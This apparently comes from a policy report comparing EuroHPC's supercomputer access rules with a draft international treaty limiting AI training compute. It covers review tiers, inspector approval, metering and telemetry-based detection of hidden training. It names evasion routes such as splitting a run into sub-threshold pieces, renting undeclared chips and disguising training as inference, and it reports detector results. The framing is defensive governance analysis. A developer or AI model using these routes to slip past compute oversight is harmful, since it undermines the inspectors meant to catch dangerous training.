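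EuroHPC treats most small projects as needing little scrutiny. Playground has "no competitive selection process", according to EuroHPC JU, probably because a bad project wastes little money. At the unofficial estimates of $1.25 to $3 per GPU-hour, a worthless Playground project wastes about $6,000 to $15,000. A treaty would need a different reason for light review, which is that small models are harmless. Evidence for that has to come from testing small models, because access rules can't provide it.

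Fixed decision times limit the burden on applicants. EuroHPC promises answers within days, and it can decide quickly because a mistake wastes only some computing time. But if a treaty authority approves a dangerous training run and someone copies the finished model, nobody can undo the mistake.

EuroHPC mostly directs expert attention to the few large requests. In its 2024 breakdown, Extreme Scale projects were about a quarter of the projects listed but had 70% of the node-hours, so experts could cover most of the computing by reading a minority of the proposals closely. The exception is startups whose EU innovation awards let them skip the review, so large requests aren't guaranteed expert review.

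EuroHPC's rules are good evidence that a public body can sort AI projects by size, but they provide no evidence about whether the small projects are safe, because EuroHPC never had to determine that.

### One firm, three requests

Suppose a firm in Lisbon builds language models for lawyers. It asks for 5,000 GPU-hours to test an idea, then 40,000 for a first product, and then 900,000 for a much larger model. It uses H100s at 40% utilisation and spends each allocation on a single training run.

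| Request | At EuroHPC | Under the MIRI draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 GPU-hours | Playground: eligibility and technical checks, answer within 2 working days | 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP: no approval needed |
| 40,000 GPU-hours | Fast Lane: the same checks, answer within 4 working days | 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP: review of code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, no deadline |
| 900,000 GPU-hours | Large Scale: technical check and expert panel, answer within 10 working days of a cut-off | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP: prohibited without a carveout |

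Both systems get stricter as the firm grows, but at different points. EuroHPC brings in its experts for the third request. The draft treaty needs them for the second, because they would have no power to approve the third. An authority that copied EuroHPC's schedule would approve the 40,000-hour run without expert review and send its experts the 900,000-hour run.

Under the draft, the first request needs no approval, but it isn't entirely private. EuroHPC's machines would all be covered clusters, and Article VII requires continuous checks on how the chips in such clusters are used. The host centre might have to declare the firm's job to the inspectors just to show that it was small.

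The second request shows how the two systems could conflict. The run would take 13 days on 128 GPUs, well within the three-month maximum for a Fast Lane allocation. But if the inspectors took four months to approve the run, the allocation would expire before the firm could start training. EuroHPC would have to let firms keep their hours while they waited, or ask them to get approval first.

For the third request, the firm has to meet a cut-off date. Granted AI's *Large Scale Access to AI factories*, a copy of the call, lists one on 30 November 2026, so the answer would come on 14 December. The panel might well approve the request. Under the draft, the answer depends on how much of the hardware's capacity the firm's engineers can use. At 24% utilisation, the rate for one large open model, the same hours provide only 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and the inspectors could approve the run. They would have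 to check the firm's planned parameters and tokens, because a firm seeking permission would have a reason to claim that its software was slow.

### A ceiling that follows capacity

EuroHPC doesn't prohibit any project for being too large. Its maximum allocations depend on how many hours each machine has to offer. The slides from the National Competence Centre in HPC list both numbers, apparently for a round of Regular access:

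| GPU section | Node-hours on offer | Maximum for one project | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MareNostrum 5 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100% |
| Leonardo | 342,092 | 220,000 | 64% |
| LUMI | 309,181 | 150,000 | 49% |
| JUPITER | 527,040 | 220,000 | 42% |

On MareNostrum 5, a single project could request all the available hours. Leonardo and JUPITER have the same maximum allocation per project, although JUPITER's chips are about three times as fast. Equal maximums are a reasonable way to share out hours, but they would make little sense as a safety limit, because the same allocation could take a project past the Strict Threshold on JUPITER and leave it well short on Leonardo.

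An authority could fix this by setting a maximum in FLOP and rejecting anything above it. This would be the part of the scheme that takes the least work, since the rejections need no experts.

Keeping the maximum in place would be harder. EuroHPC's ceilings tend to rise when it gets more machines, and EuroHPC JU promises in *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026) to expand capacity "significantly". A full-scale gigafactory, with 75,000 chips like the H100, could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in just over nine hours.

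A treaty's maximum for training compute has to stay fixed or fall, because developers learn to get more out of the same compute. Scholefield and colleagues report that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want states to review their threshold at least once a year, while Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest every couple of months. A body whose job is to supply companies with computing would be under constant pressure to decide these reviews in the companies' favour. This seems a good reason to have a separate body set the limit.

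### Reviewing for danger

Since EuroHPC's experts look for merit and not for danger, the obvious repair is to keep the levels of review and change the questions.

But the experts have to be able to answer the new questions. They can judge a proposal's merit by comparing it with earlier work in the field, but they have much less evidence for judging its danger because the model doesn't exist yet. Even tests on a finished model can be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be no help to an amateur who wants to build a weapon.

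The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by asking inspectors questions they can settle: whether the code uses only methods on the whitelist, whether the FLOP estimate is right, and whether they have seen all the data. These questions are closer to EuroHPC's technical assessment than to its merit review. The treaty's middle tier would then be a long and intrusive checklist that leaves much less room for expert judgement than the word "review" suggests. The weakness is that a training run can pass every item and still produce a dangerous model.

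Miotti and Wasil argue for another approach, in which developers should have to give "affirmative evidence of safety" so that a regulator doesn't have to prove danger. In EuroHPC's scientific modes, teams similarly use measurements from a small allocation to show that their software is ready for a large one. A treaty authority could ask a developer to train and test a small version of the model first. The Lisbon firm could then present its 5,000-hour model as evidence when it applied for the 40,000-hour run.

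This would catch models that are already worrying when small, but not abilities that appear only in the larger version. So the questions can change, but the answers will be less reliable than the ones EuroHPC gets.

### Adding up related runs

EuroHPC counts the hours in a project, not the training runs or models that use them. A startup that wants 900,000 GPU-hours could, in theory, avoid review by the expert panel by applying for 18 maximum Fast Lane allocations. (The Playground and Fast Lane call pages list no limit on repeat applications, although the detailed terms may set one.) This hardly matters when the aim is to share out machine time, because at worst the startup would get more free time than the panel would have given it.

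The same trick would be far more serious under a treaty. The Lisbon firm could split its prohibited run into 130 pieces, each just under 10^22 FLOP. If inspectors counted the pieces separately, the firm wouldn't have to report any of them.

Two other parts of the draft address this kind of evasion. Article V prohibits spreading chips over several sites, or rotating them, to escape monitoring. Article VIII restricts research into training methods designed to get around the thresholds. The draft has no equally clear rule for adding up runs. Inspectors would probably count 130 pieces of one job as a single run, but they might not if the pieces were months apart and used different data.

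A better fix is to keep a running total of compute for each model. The total would start with the compute used to build whatever model the developer started from, and each later run would add to it. The EU's AI Act already counts compute cumulatively in much this way. A total per model would also avoid the opposite mistake of adding up largely unrelated runs, such as those for the 38 separate language models that OpenEuroLLM trained with a partner.

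EuroHPC could supply some of the figures from its allocations and the final reports it requires, but only for its own machines. If the firm trained half of the pieces on a commercial cloud, EuroHPC's records would show only half of the total. The count has to include every machine used to train the model, in any country, so every operator of a large cluster would have to keep compatible records.

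### Buying computing elsewhere

A company that EuroHPC turns down can rent the same amount of computing time from a cloud provider. Changing the application procedure cannot prevent this, because the procedure only controls access to EuroHPC's own machines.

The chip controls in the MIRI draft would track new chips from the factory onwards and cover commercial clouds as well as EuroHPC. A company from a country outside the agreement could still rent chips in member countries, but inspectors would monitor those chips too. Scher and colleagues add that members could ban such rentals altogether.

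If the Lisbon firm ignored a refusal and used 16 undeclared H100s, the 900,000-hour run would take more than six years and the 40,000-hour run would take 104 days. A treaty with working chip controls could therefore enforce its prohibition of very large runs, but a firm willing to wait could get around a refusal in the lower part of the middle tier.

Scholefield and colleagues describe two proposals that would close the gap differently, by letting only a public institution train large models. Tolga Bilge would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would prohibit everyone, including the laboratory, from training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would have a multinational consortium do all training above 10^24 FLOP.

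An institution like that would resemble EuroHPC much more closely than the MIRI draft does. If one laboratory owned the only machines on which anyone could legally train a large model, giving a project machine time and giving it permission would be the same decision. EuroHPC's experience with calls, reviewers and queues would be directly useful. But the laboratory would need chip controls to protect its monopoly, so creating it would not remove the hardest part of the problem. It would also concentrate the most powerful models in one place.

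### Consent from two rivals

EuroHPC's member states argue about money and rules, but they agreed on the access policy and left most individual decisions to experts and staff, so a startup doesn't need every state's approval. The states also have little reason to sabotage each other's startups, since all of them pay for the machines and hope to benefit.

Under Article IV, either the American or the Chinese inspectors could refuse a promising company in a rival country, or in a third country that had annoyed their government, possibly for commercial reasons.

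Requiring both governments to approve each run can be defended. The two governments don't trust each other, so neither would accept a system that let the other approve its own runs. Each also has a reason to be reasonable, because it needs the other's signature. If they retaliate against each other and no run gets approved, there is less AI training, which MIRI considers safer. A state that joined because it expected the middle tier to work would see that outcome differently.

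A milder arrangement would have the two governments negotiate the standards and let the Technical Body apply them, while keeping a right to object to particular runs. The draft already gives each member of the Executive Council a veto over the body's decisions, so the main change would be to remove the second layer of consent. The draft also uses a "presumption of approval" for chip sales between members and for some carveouts. If the same presumption applied to training runs, a run would go ahead unless a government stopped it.

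This would be faster and much more like EuroHPC, but both governments would have to choose the Technical Body's staff together and trust them. Whether they could is a political question that EuroHPC's record can't settle, because its members started out as allies.

### A weather model and a language model

Size may also be the wrong basis for deciding how much review a project gets. Suppose two companies each plan a training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 350,000 H100 GPU-hours. One sells wind forecasts to power companies and wants to train a model on decades of weather measurements. The other wants to train a general language model on text and code.

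EuroHPC would treat the two runs alike. Both would apply for Large Scale access, and the same panel would judge them on innovation and impact. Without a carveout, the MIRI draft would also treat them alike, because both fall between its thresholds.

The weather model and the language model carry very different risks. If they turn out better than expected, the weather model produces better maps of wind and pressure, but the language model may be able to write malicious software or help with AI research, whether or not its developer wanted that.

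Compute remains the best first filter for the authority to use, with exceptions for particular kinds of model, because none of the alternatives researchers have considered would work as an automatic trigger. Scholefield and colleagues list these alternatives: a model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and expected capabilities. Heim and Koessler find architecture "hard to quantify" and see no objective way to measure the quality of data. PauseAI, a campaign group, includes expected capabilities in its threshold but admits that they are hard to predict.

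Carveouts are the draft's version of such exceptions. Weather forecasting isn't among the examples in Article IV, but Article VIII names climate modelling as research that the agreement permits and encourages, so it would be a natural candidate. A carveout could help the forecasting company in two ways:

- At 5 × 10^23 FLOP, its run could get a presumption of approval, while the language model went through the full procedure.
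- At 2 × 10^24 FLOP, it could train under the Technical Body's oversight, while the language model would be illegal.

Without a carveout, that larger weather run would be treated as an attempt to build superintelligence. Under Article II, members are to assume this aim for any unauthorised development beyond the limits, whatever the developer says it is for.

The draft also has an odd effect on forecasters who switch to AI. Article IV doesn't limit traditional weather simulations of any size, because they calculate the physics of the atmosphere and train nothing. A forecaster that replaced its simulation with an AI model might need approval for the first time, even if it used less computing overall.

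A company could label a language model as a weather model, so someone has to check. The inspectors' access to training data helps, because an archive of temperature readings looks nothing like a collection of books and computer code. Telling the two kinds of data apart is much easier than predicting what a language model will be able to do. Mixed cases, such as a medical model trained on millions of scientific papers, would be harder.

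A narrow purpose doesn't guarantee safety either. The draft also encourages research on drug discovery, and a model good at designing medicines might also be good at designing poisons. This risk matters less to Scher and colleagues, whose main concern is superintelligence. A treaty also meant to prevent misuse would need narrower carveouts, or conditions on them.

### Could inspectors decide in days?

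EuroHPC takes longer to decide when it reviews more deeply. It promises a decision within days for the industrial modes, but the scientific modes take one to six months, and EuroHPC JU still gave those longer times in June 2026. AI for Science takes a month although its projects are far below the Large Scale maximum, so the extra time seems to come from the deeper review rather than project size.

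Some of this delay wouldn't carry over to a treaty. When proposals compete, reviewers have to wait for the deadline, read all of them and agree on a ranking. Inspectors who check each run against a fixed standard don't need a ranking, and could start on the day an application arrives. Their review would therefore probably take less than the six months for Extreme Scale.

The ten working days for Large Scale are probably too few. EuroHPC's reviewers read a proposal, while the draft's inspectors would have to examine a developer's code and data. Tilde trained its model on about 2 trillion tokens. Reading them all at five tokens a second, without a break, would take one person more than 12,000 years, so the inspectors would have to rely on samples and automated searches. They would also have to log everything they opened, because the data could include medical records or trade secrets.

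On-site inspectors could speed this up. As precedents for monitoring data centres, Scher and colleagues mention that American nuclear plants have two resident government inspectors each and that meat producers can't slaughter animals unless an inspector is on site. Meat inspectors keep up with production because they are there every day and look for the same things each time. Resident inspectors at a large computing centre could get to know its regular users. If a firm wanted to repeat an approved run with slightly more data, the inspectors might need only a few days to review it.

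A few weeks seems more realistic for reviewing a new general-purpose model from an unfamiliar developer, if the inspectors have enough staff. This is a guess, because nobody has carried out such a review.

The draft sets no deadline for it. It does set short deadlines for other things:

- A state has 24 hours to open a suspected site after the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection.
- A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to provide clarification.
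- States must give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.

Scher and colleagues chose five days rather than the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten because AI advances quickly. All of these deadlines apply to states that must open, answer or report something.

Portugal could complain on the Lisbon firm's behalf if, for example, the American inspector never answered. The United States would have to give Portugal a clarification within five days. If Portugal wasn't satisfied, it could go to the Executive Council, where the United States has a veto.

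A treaty could add a deadline, but it would have to say what happens when the inspectors miss it. Automatic approval would let firms plan as easily as they do with EuroHPC. But an overworked inspectorate would then approve runs that nobody had examined, and a developer with something to hide could submit many applications at once to make that more likely. If applications were instead refused automatically, with a duty to give reasons and a right to apply again, harmless runs would sometimes be blocked. Automatic refusal is the better default for an authority that exists to prevent irreversible mistakes, though it gives firms much less certainty than EuroHPC's promise does.

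The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose largely avoids this choice because it doesn't make developers wait for consent. Review could take weeks without delaying a harmless run, but a dangerous run would already be under way before auditors finished their review.

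## What happens if an approved project does something else?

Suppose EuroHPC gives a startup 40,000 GPU-hours to train a model that summarises insurance claims, and the startup uses them to train one that finds security flaws in software. EuroHPC JU explains that it manages its share of the access time, but the host centres operate the machines. The centre's staff are therefore most likely to notice the switch. They can easily find out how many hours the startup has used, but it is much harder to find out what it used them for.

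### Metering and size limits

A host centre has to count hours to keep projects within their allocations. A EuroHPC hosting agreement on the contract website Law Insider has a clause on "Accounting of Access time", so centres presumably also have to report those hours to EuroHPC.

The access policy of CINECA (2024), Leonardo's host centre, applies to all its users and gives each project an authorised budget. A project loses the right to use the machine when its budget is used up or its time runs out. A startup that needs 60,000 GPU-hours but has only 40,000 must stop at 40,000, and the centre can enforce this without knowing anything about the model.

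Under a treaty, metering could rule out some violations altogether. An H100 running at its full 8-bit speed, which no real training run sustains, does about 7.1 × 10^18 operations an hour. Even at that speed, reaching the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP would take about 140,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times the Fast Lane maximum. No Playground or Fast Lane project on H100s could therefore cross that threshold with its allocation alone, whatever it was doing.

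The lower limits are harder to guarantee this way. At the same speed, a project could reach the draft's post-training limit with about 14,000 GPU-hours and the Monitored Threshold with about 1,400, less than a third of a Playground allocation. The guarantee also covers only one allocation, so an authority would still have to add up related runs.

Monthly limits slow large projects down. MareNostrum 5 has 339,000 GPU-hours a month for Large Scale users, and a project that got all of them would need just over two months to reach the Strict Threshold at 40% utilisation. That would give the centre time to notice a run approaching the threshold, although faster chips would shorten that time.

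### Reports and changes of plan

All users have to submit a report after their allocation ends. Granted's copy of the Large Scale call lists a progress report as well as a final one. EuroHPC JU lists only a final report for Playground, which makes sense because Playground projects are much shorter.

Project teams write these reports themselves. A startup that changed its plans for ordinary business reasons would probably say so, but one with something to hide could just describe the insurance model. The final report also comes too late to stop anything. It would be useful to a treaty authority mainly as a written statement, because a developer caught lying in it could not claim to have misunderstood the rules.

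The call pages for Playground and Large Scale describe no procedure for extending a project or changing its aims, though the detailed terms may contain one. In Playground and Fast Lane, a firm that needs more time can perhaps apply again, since it gets an answer within days.

Under CINECA's policy, the right to use the machine ends when a project's original purpose is no longer valid. A project leader who moves to another organisation must contact the body that awarded the hours to check that the project is still eligible. The policy requires no similar check when a leader stays in the same job but trains a different model.

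### When a centre can stop a project

The startup in the example would break CINECA's rules even if its new model were legal, because users may use the machine only for the purposes for which the centre opened their account. The rules also forbid illegal activity, attempts to get around security controls, and any use that the EU's AI Act does not allow. The AI Act condition does not add a size limit.

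The centre has two ways to act:

- It can suspend a user's access if necessary and prohibit any program that it reasonably considers a security threat. This power appears among the rules on protecting the machine.
- For other breaches, it notifies the user in writing. If the breach continues, or is serious enough, it can withdraw access and start disciplinary or legal proceedings.

Warning people first is sensible for a supercomputing centre, where many breaches are probably mistakes. It would be risky as a general rule under a treaty, because a developer could finish a training run during the warning process. But the exception for serious breaches would let the centre act without waiting for a second violation.

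In the United States, ACCESS, a programme that allocates time on American research computers, similarly requires users to do only work consistent with the goals in their approved request. The organisation that granted access, the project leader and the computing centre can each suspend or terminate a user's access, and the user must comply immediately. Making approval conditional on a declared purpose is therefore normal for public computing, but enforcing that condition depends on someone discovering the breach.

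### What a job record contains

On most supercomputers, users submit jobs to a program called a scheduler, which starts each job when enough chips are free. The scheduler typically records the user's name, the project, the number and type of nodes, the start and end times, and whether the job finished or crashed.

If the startup ran a job on 32 nodes with four GPUs each for 50 hours, the record would show 6,400 GPU-hours. It would look the same whether the job was for the insurance model or the model that finds security flaws. A user can usually name a job, but the name doesn't have to be accurate. The record doesn't contain the model's parameters, its training data or its purpose, and it may not distinguish training from inference.

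Centres mostly learn what data a project uses from its users. CINECA's users must tell the centre if their work involves personal data and get its written permission before loading any. CEA's *TGCC User Policy* (2025), which covers a French supercomputing centre, requires users who create files subject to French data protection law to handle the legal procedures themselves. Neither rule relies on the centre inspecting a project's training data.

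The centre's disks hold more evidence, including projects' code, data and saved models. Staff with administrator rights could normally open these files, but contracts limit what they may do with them. EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), a draft contract with host centres, has separate clauses on confidentiality and personal data. CINECA promises to use stored information only for administration, operations, monitoring and security.

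Evidence of what a project trained can also be lost. CINECA keeps a username open for a limited period after a project ends so that the user can download files, then deletes everything in the user's personal workspace. An inspector who arrived a year later might find a complete record of the GPU-hours but no trace of the model.

### Can a provider tell training from other work?

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that a treaty that restricts training but allows inference requires some way to tell them apart. The researchers collected telemetry, the readings that a computer takes from its own chips while they work, from 152 workloads: 93 training runs, 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to machine learning. They had disguised 59 of the training runs as something else, so the data include many of the cases an inspector would worry about.

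The "zero overhead" in the title is important because closer measurement can make a job much slower. The paper compares its approach with WAVE, a method by Xu and colleagues that identified inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy but added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. A busy supercomputing centre could not measure every job this way, although it might be able to measure a short sample of a suspicious one.

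Whoever controls a machine may be able to falsify its telemetry. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) therefore tests signals that remain available when an inspector trusts neither the chip nor the computer around it. The paper measures changes in timing and memory delays as other work competes for the GPU, which reveal patterns in how the GPU is being used. These patterns might show that a supposedly idle chip was busy, but identifying the model it was training would require much more information.

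Another option is to measure electricity from outside the chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 with a Rogowski probe, a coil that fits around a cable. The 930 five-second recordings cover 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads.

Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models it had not seen. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.955 across the three classes. The clearest sign of training was the step that updates the model's parameters, because inference has no such step.

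The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference and made another 680 recordings. They trained a tougher detector on some of the disguises and tested it on one they had left out. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the four, so a determined developer might still have evaded detection with the fourth.

Simple equipment may be enough. The researchers took 10 million readings a second, but the useful signal from AI work was mostly below about 20 kHz. In principle, a sensor that takes around 40,000 readings a second could capture that.

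A centre also wouldn't need a sensor on every GPU to find a very large run. A run that reached the Strict Threshold in three months at 40% utilisation would occupy about 317 H100s. If a random 2% of the centre's GPUs had sensors, and users didn't know which ones, the run would have about a 0.2% chance of missing them all.

False alarms are a bigger problem at this scale. A detector with a 3% error rate would mislabel about 900 of EuroHPC's roughly 30,000 GPUs at any given moment. Repeating the measurement would help if the errors were random, but an unusual simulation that resembles training once will probably resemble it again. The study also covered one chip at a time, whereas large training runs use hundreds of chips that constantly exchange data. It's unclear whether that makes training easier or harder to recognise.

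The power study treats the machine's operator as the adversary. On a EuroHPC machine, the operator is a public centre and the startup is a user, so the centre could check the startup with ordinary telemetry. American and Chinese inspectors would have less reason to trust a European centre's readings, especially if its government wanted the project to succeed, so they would probably want their own sensors.

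### Checking a declared purpose

Even a perfect detector would classify the work on both of the startup's models as training. That classification and the number of GPU-hours may be enough to enforce a limit on training. But an inspector needs evidence about the insurance model itself to confirm that the startup trained it.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a set of H200 recordings that includes training episodes hidden in work declared as serving (inference). It also cites a review of nuclear warhead verification, a field that distinguishes attribute tests from template tests. An attribute test checks whether an object has a certain property, such as containing plutonium. A template test compares the object with a reference that inspectors already trust.

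Detecting training is an attribute test. A template test for AI might run the startup's declared code on a trusted machine and compare the power draw with that of the real job. A mismatch would be a good reason to investigate, but a match would be weaker evidence about the job's purpose, because two language models of the same design could draw power in much the same pattern while training on completely different text.

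Inspectors can learn more by repeating part of the training, which the MIRI draft allows. Tilde's run on LUMI took about 1.5 million GPU-hours and 450,000 steps, or about 3.3 GPU-hours per step. Repeating 1,000 steps would take about 3,300 GPU-hours, less than a Playground allocation.

The inspectors would start from one of the developer's checkpoints, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the developer's next checkpoint. The two should be close, though they might not match exactly because parallel chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. A close match would be strong evidence that this part of the run went as declared. The centre would have to keep the code, the data in the order it was used, and enough checkpoints to make this check possible.

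### What the MIRI draft demands during a run

Scher and colleagues' draft would have the Technical Body keep supervising a run after the American and Chinese inspectors approve it. The table compares the draft's main demands and tools with what a public supercomputing centre can do now.

| In the draft | What a centre can already do | What it would still need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations of what the chips are doing | List users, chips and hours | A description of each model, its data and its purpose |
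| Continuous checks on chip use | Meter hours and read telemetry | Sensors or staff that foreign inspectors trust |
| Repeats of declared jobs | Provide the chips | Saved code, data and checkpoints, and reserved machine time |
| Reports of pre-approved changes | Log when jobs start and stop | A record of the approved code and every change to it |
| Checkpoints on request | Store them for the project | A clear right to share them, and a secure place to test them |
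| A pause for one run | Stop the job and suspend the account | Authority to act on the Technical Body's order |
| A pause for a class of runs | Stop the jobs, once someone identifies them | A register of runs by type and method |

The rule on changes is practical, because developers rarely finish a long run exactly as planned. The Technical Body would approve a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer would report any that it made. A centre could check for changes by storing a digital fingerprint of the approved code and comparing it with the current code whenever a job restarts. Long training runs restart often anyway, because supercomputing centres usually limit how long a single job may run. The comparison would detect a change, but a person would have to judge whether it was on the approved list.

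Checkpoints are technically easy to provide. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters, such as Tilde's, takes up 60 gigabytes. Providing them is harder legally because CINECA treats data as the user's property, though it can authorise third parties to use stored information for monitoring and security. A treaty inspector might qualify, but a centre would be wise to write this into its terms before anyone asks for a checkpoint.

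The final checkpoint is also the finished model, so anyone who copies it can use it. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the facility, yet it requires states to give checkpoints to the Technical Body on request and leaves the details to an annex. Testing the checkpoints on the centre's own machines would reduce the risk of theft and seems compatible with both rules.

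Centres can already stop jobs, but under the draft they would also have to stop a run if the partly trained model looked dangerous, even when the developer had followed every rule. CINECA's power to act against security threats probably doesn't extend that far, because a model can be good at finding security flaws without endangering the machine that trains it. The centre would also need outside specialists to test the model during the run, because supercomputing staff know how to make software run efficiently, but testing for dangerous capabilities is a different skill.

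Some of the draft's other tools would work badly on a public supercomputer. Article VII lets the Technical Body restrict the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does. Restricting them on a machine that EuroHPC built partly for training would defeat that purpose and slow down large scientific simulations that depend on fast connections. Article V asks states to avoid keeping AI chips alongside other computers, but EuroHPC's machines often combine them. Scher and colleagues accept that this separation isn't strictly necessary.

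They also want monitoring mechanisms inside the chips, but in 2025 they thought secure versions could take another two to five years. Until then, inspectors would have to rely mainly on physical access. If the Technical Body decided it still couldn't rule out prohibited use, the centre would have to switch off the AI hardware, which would also stop any climate or chemistry projects on the same chips.
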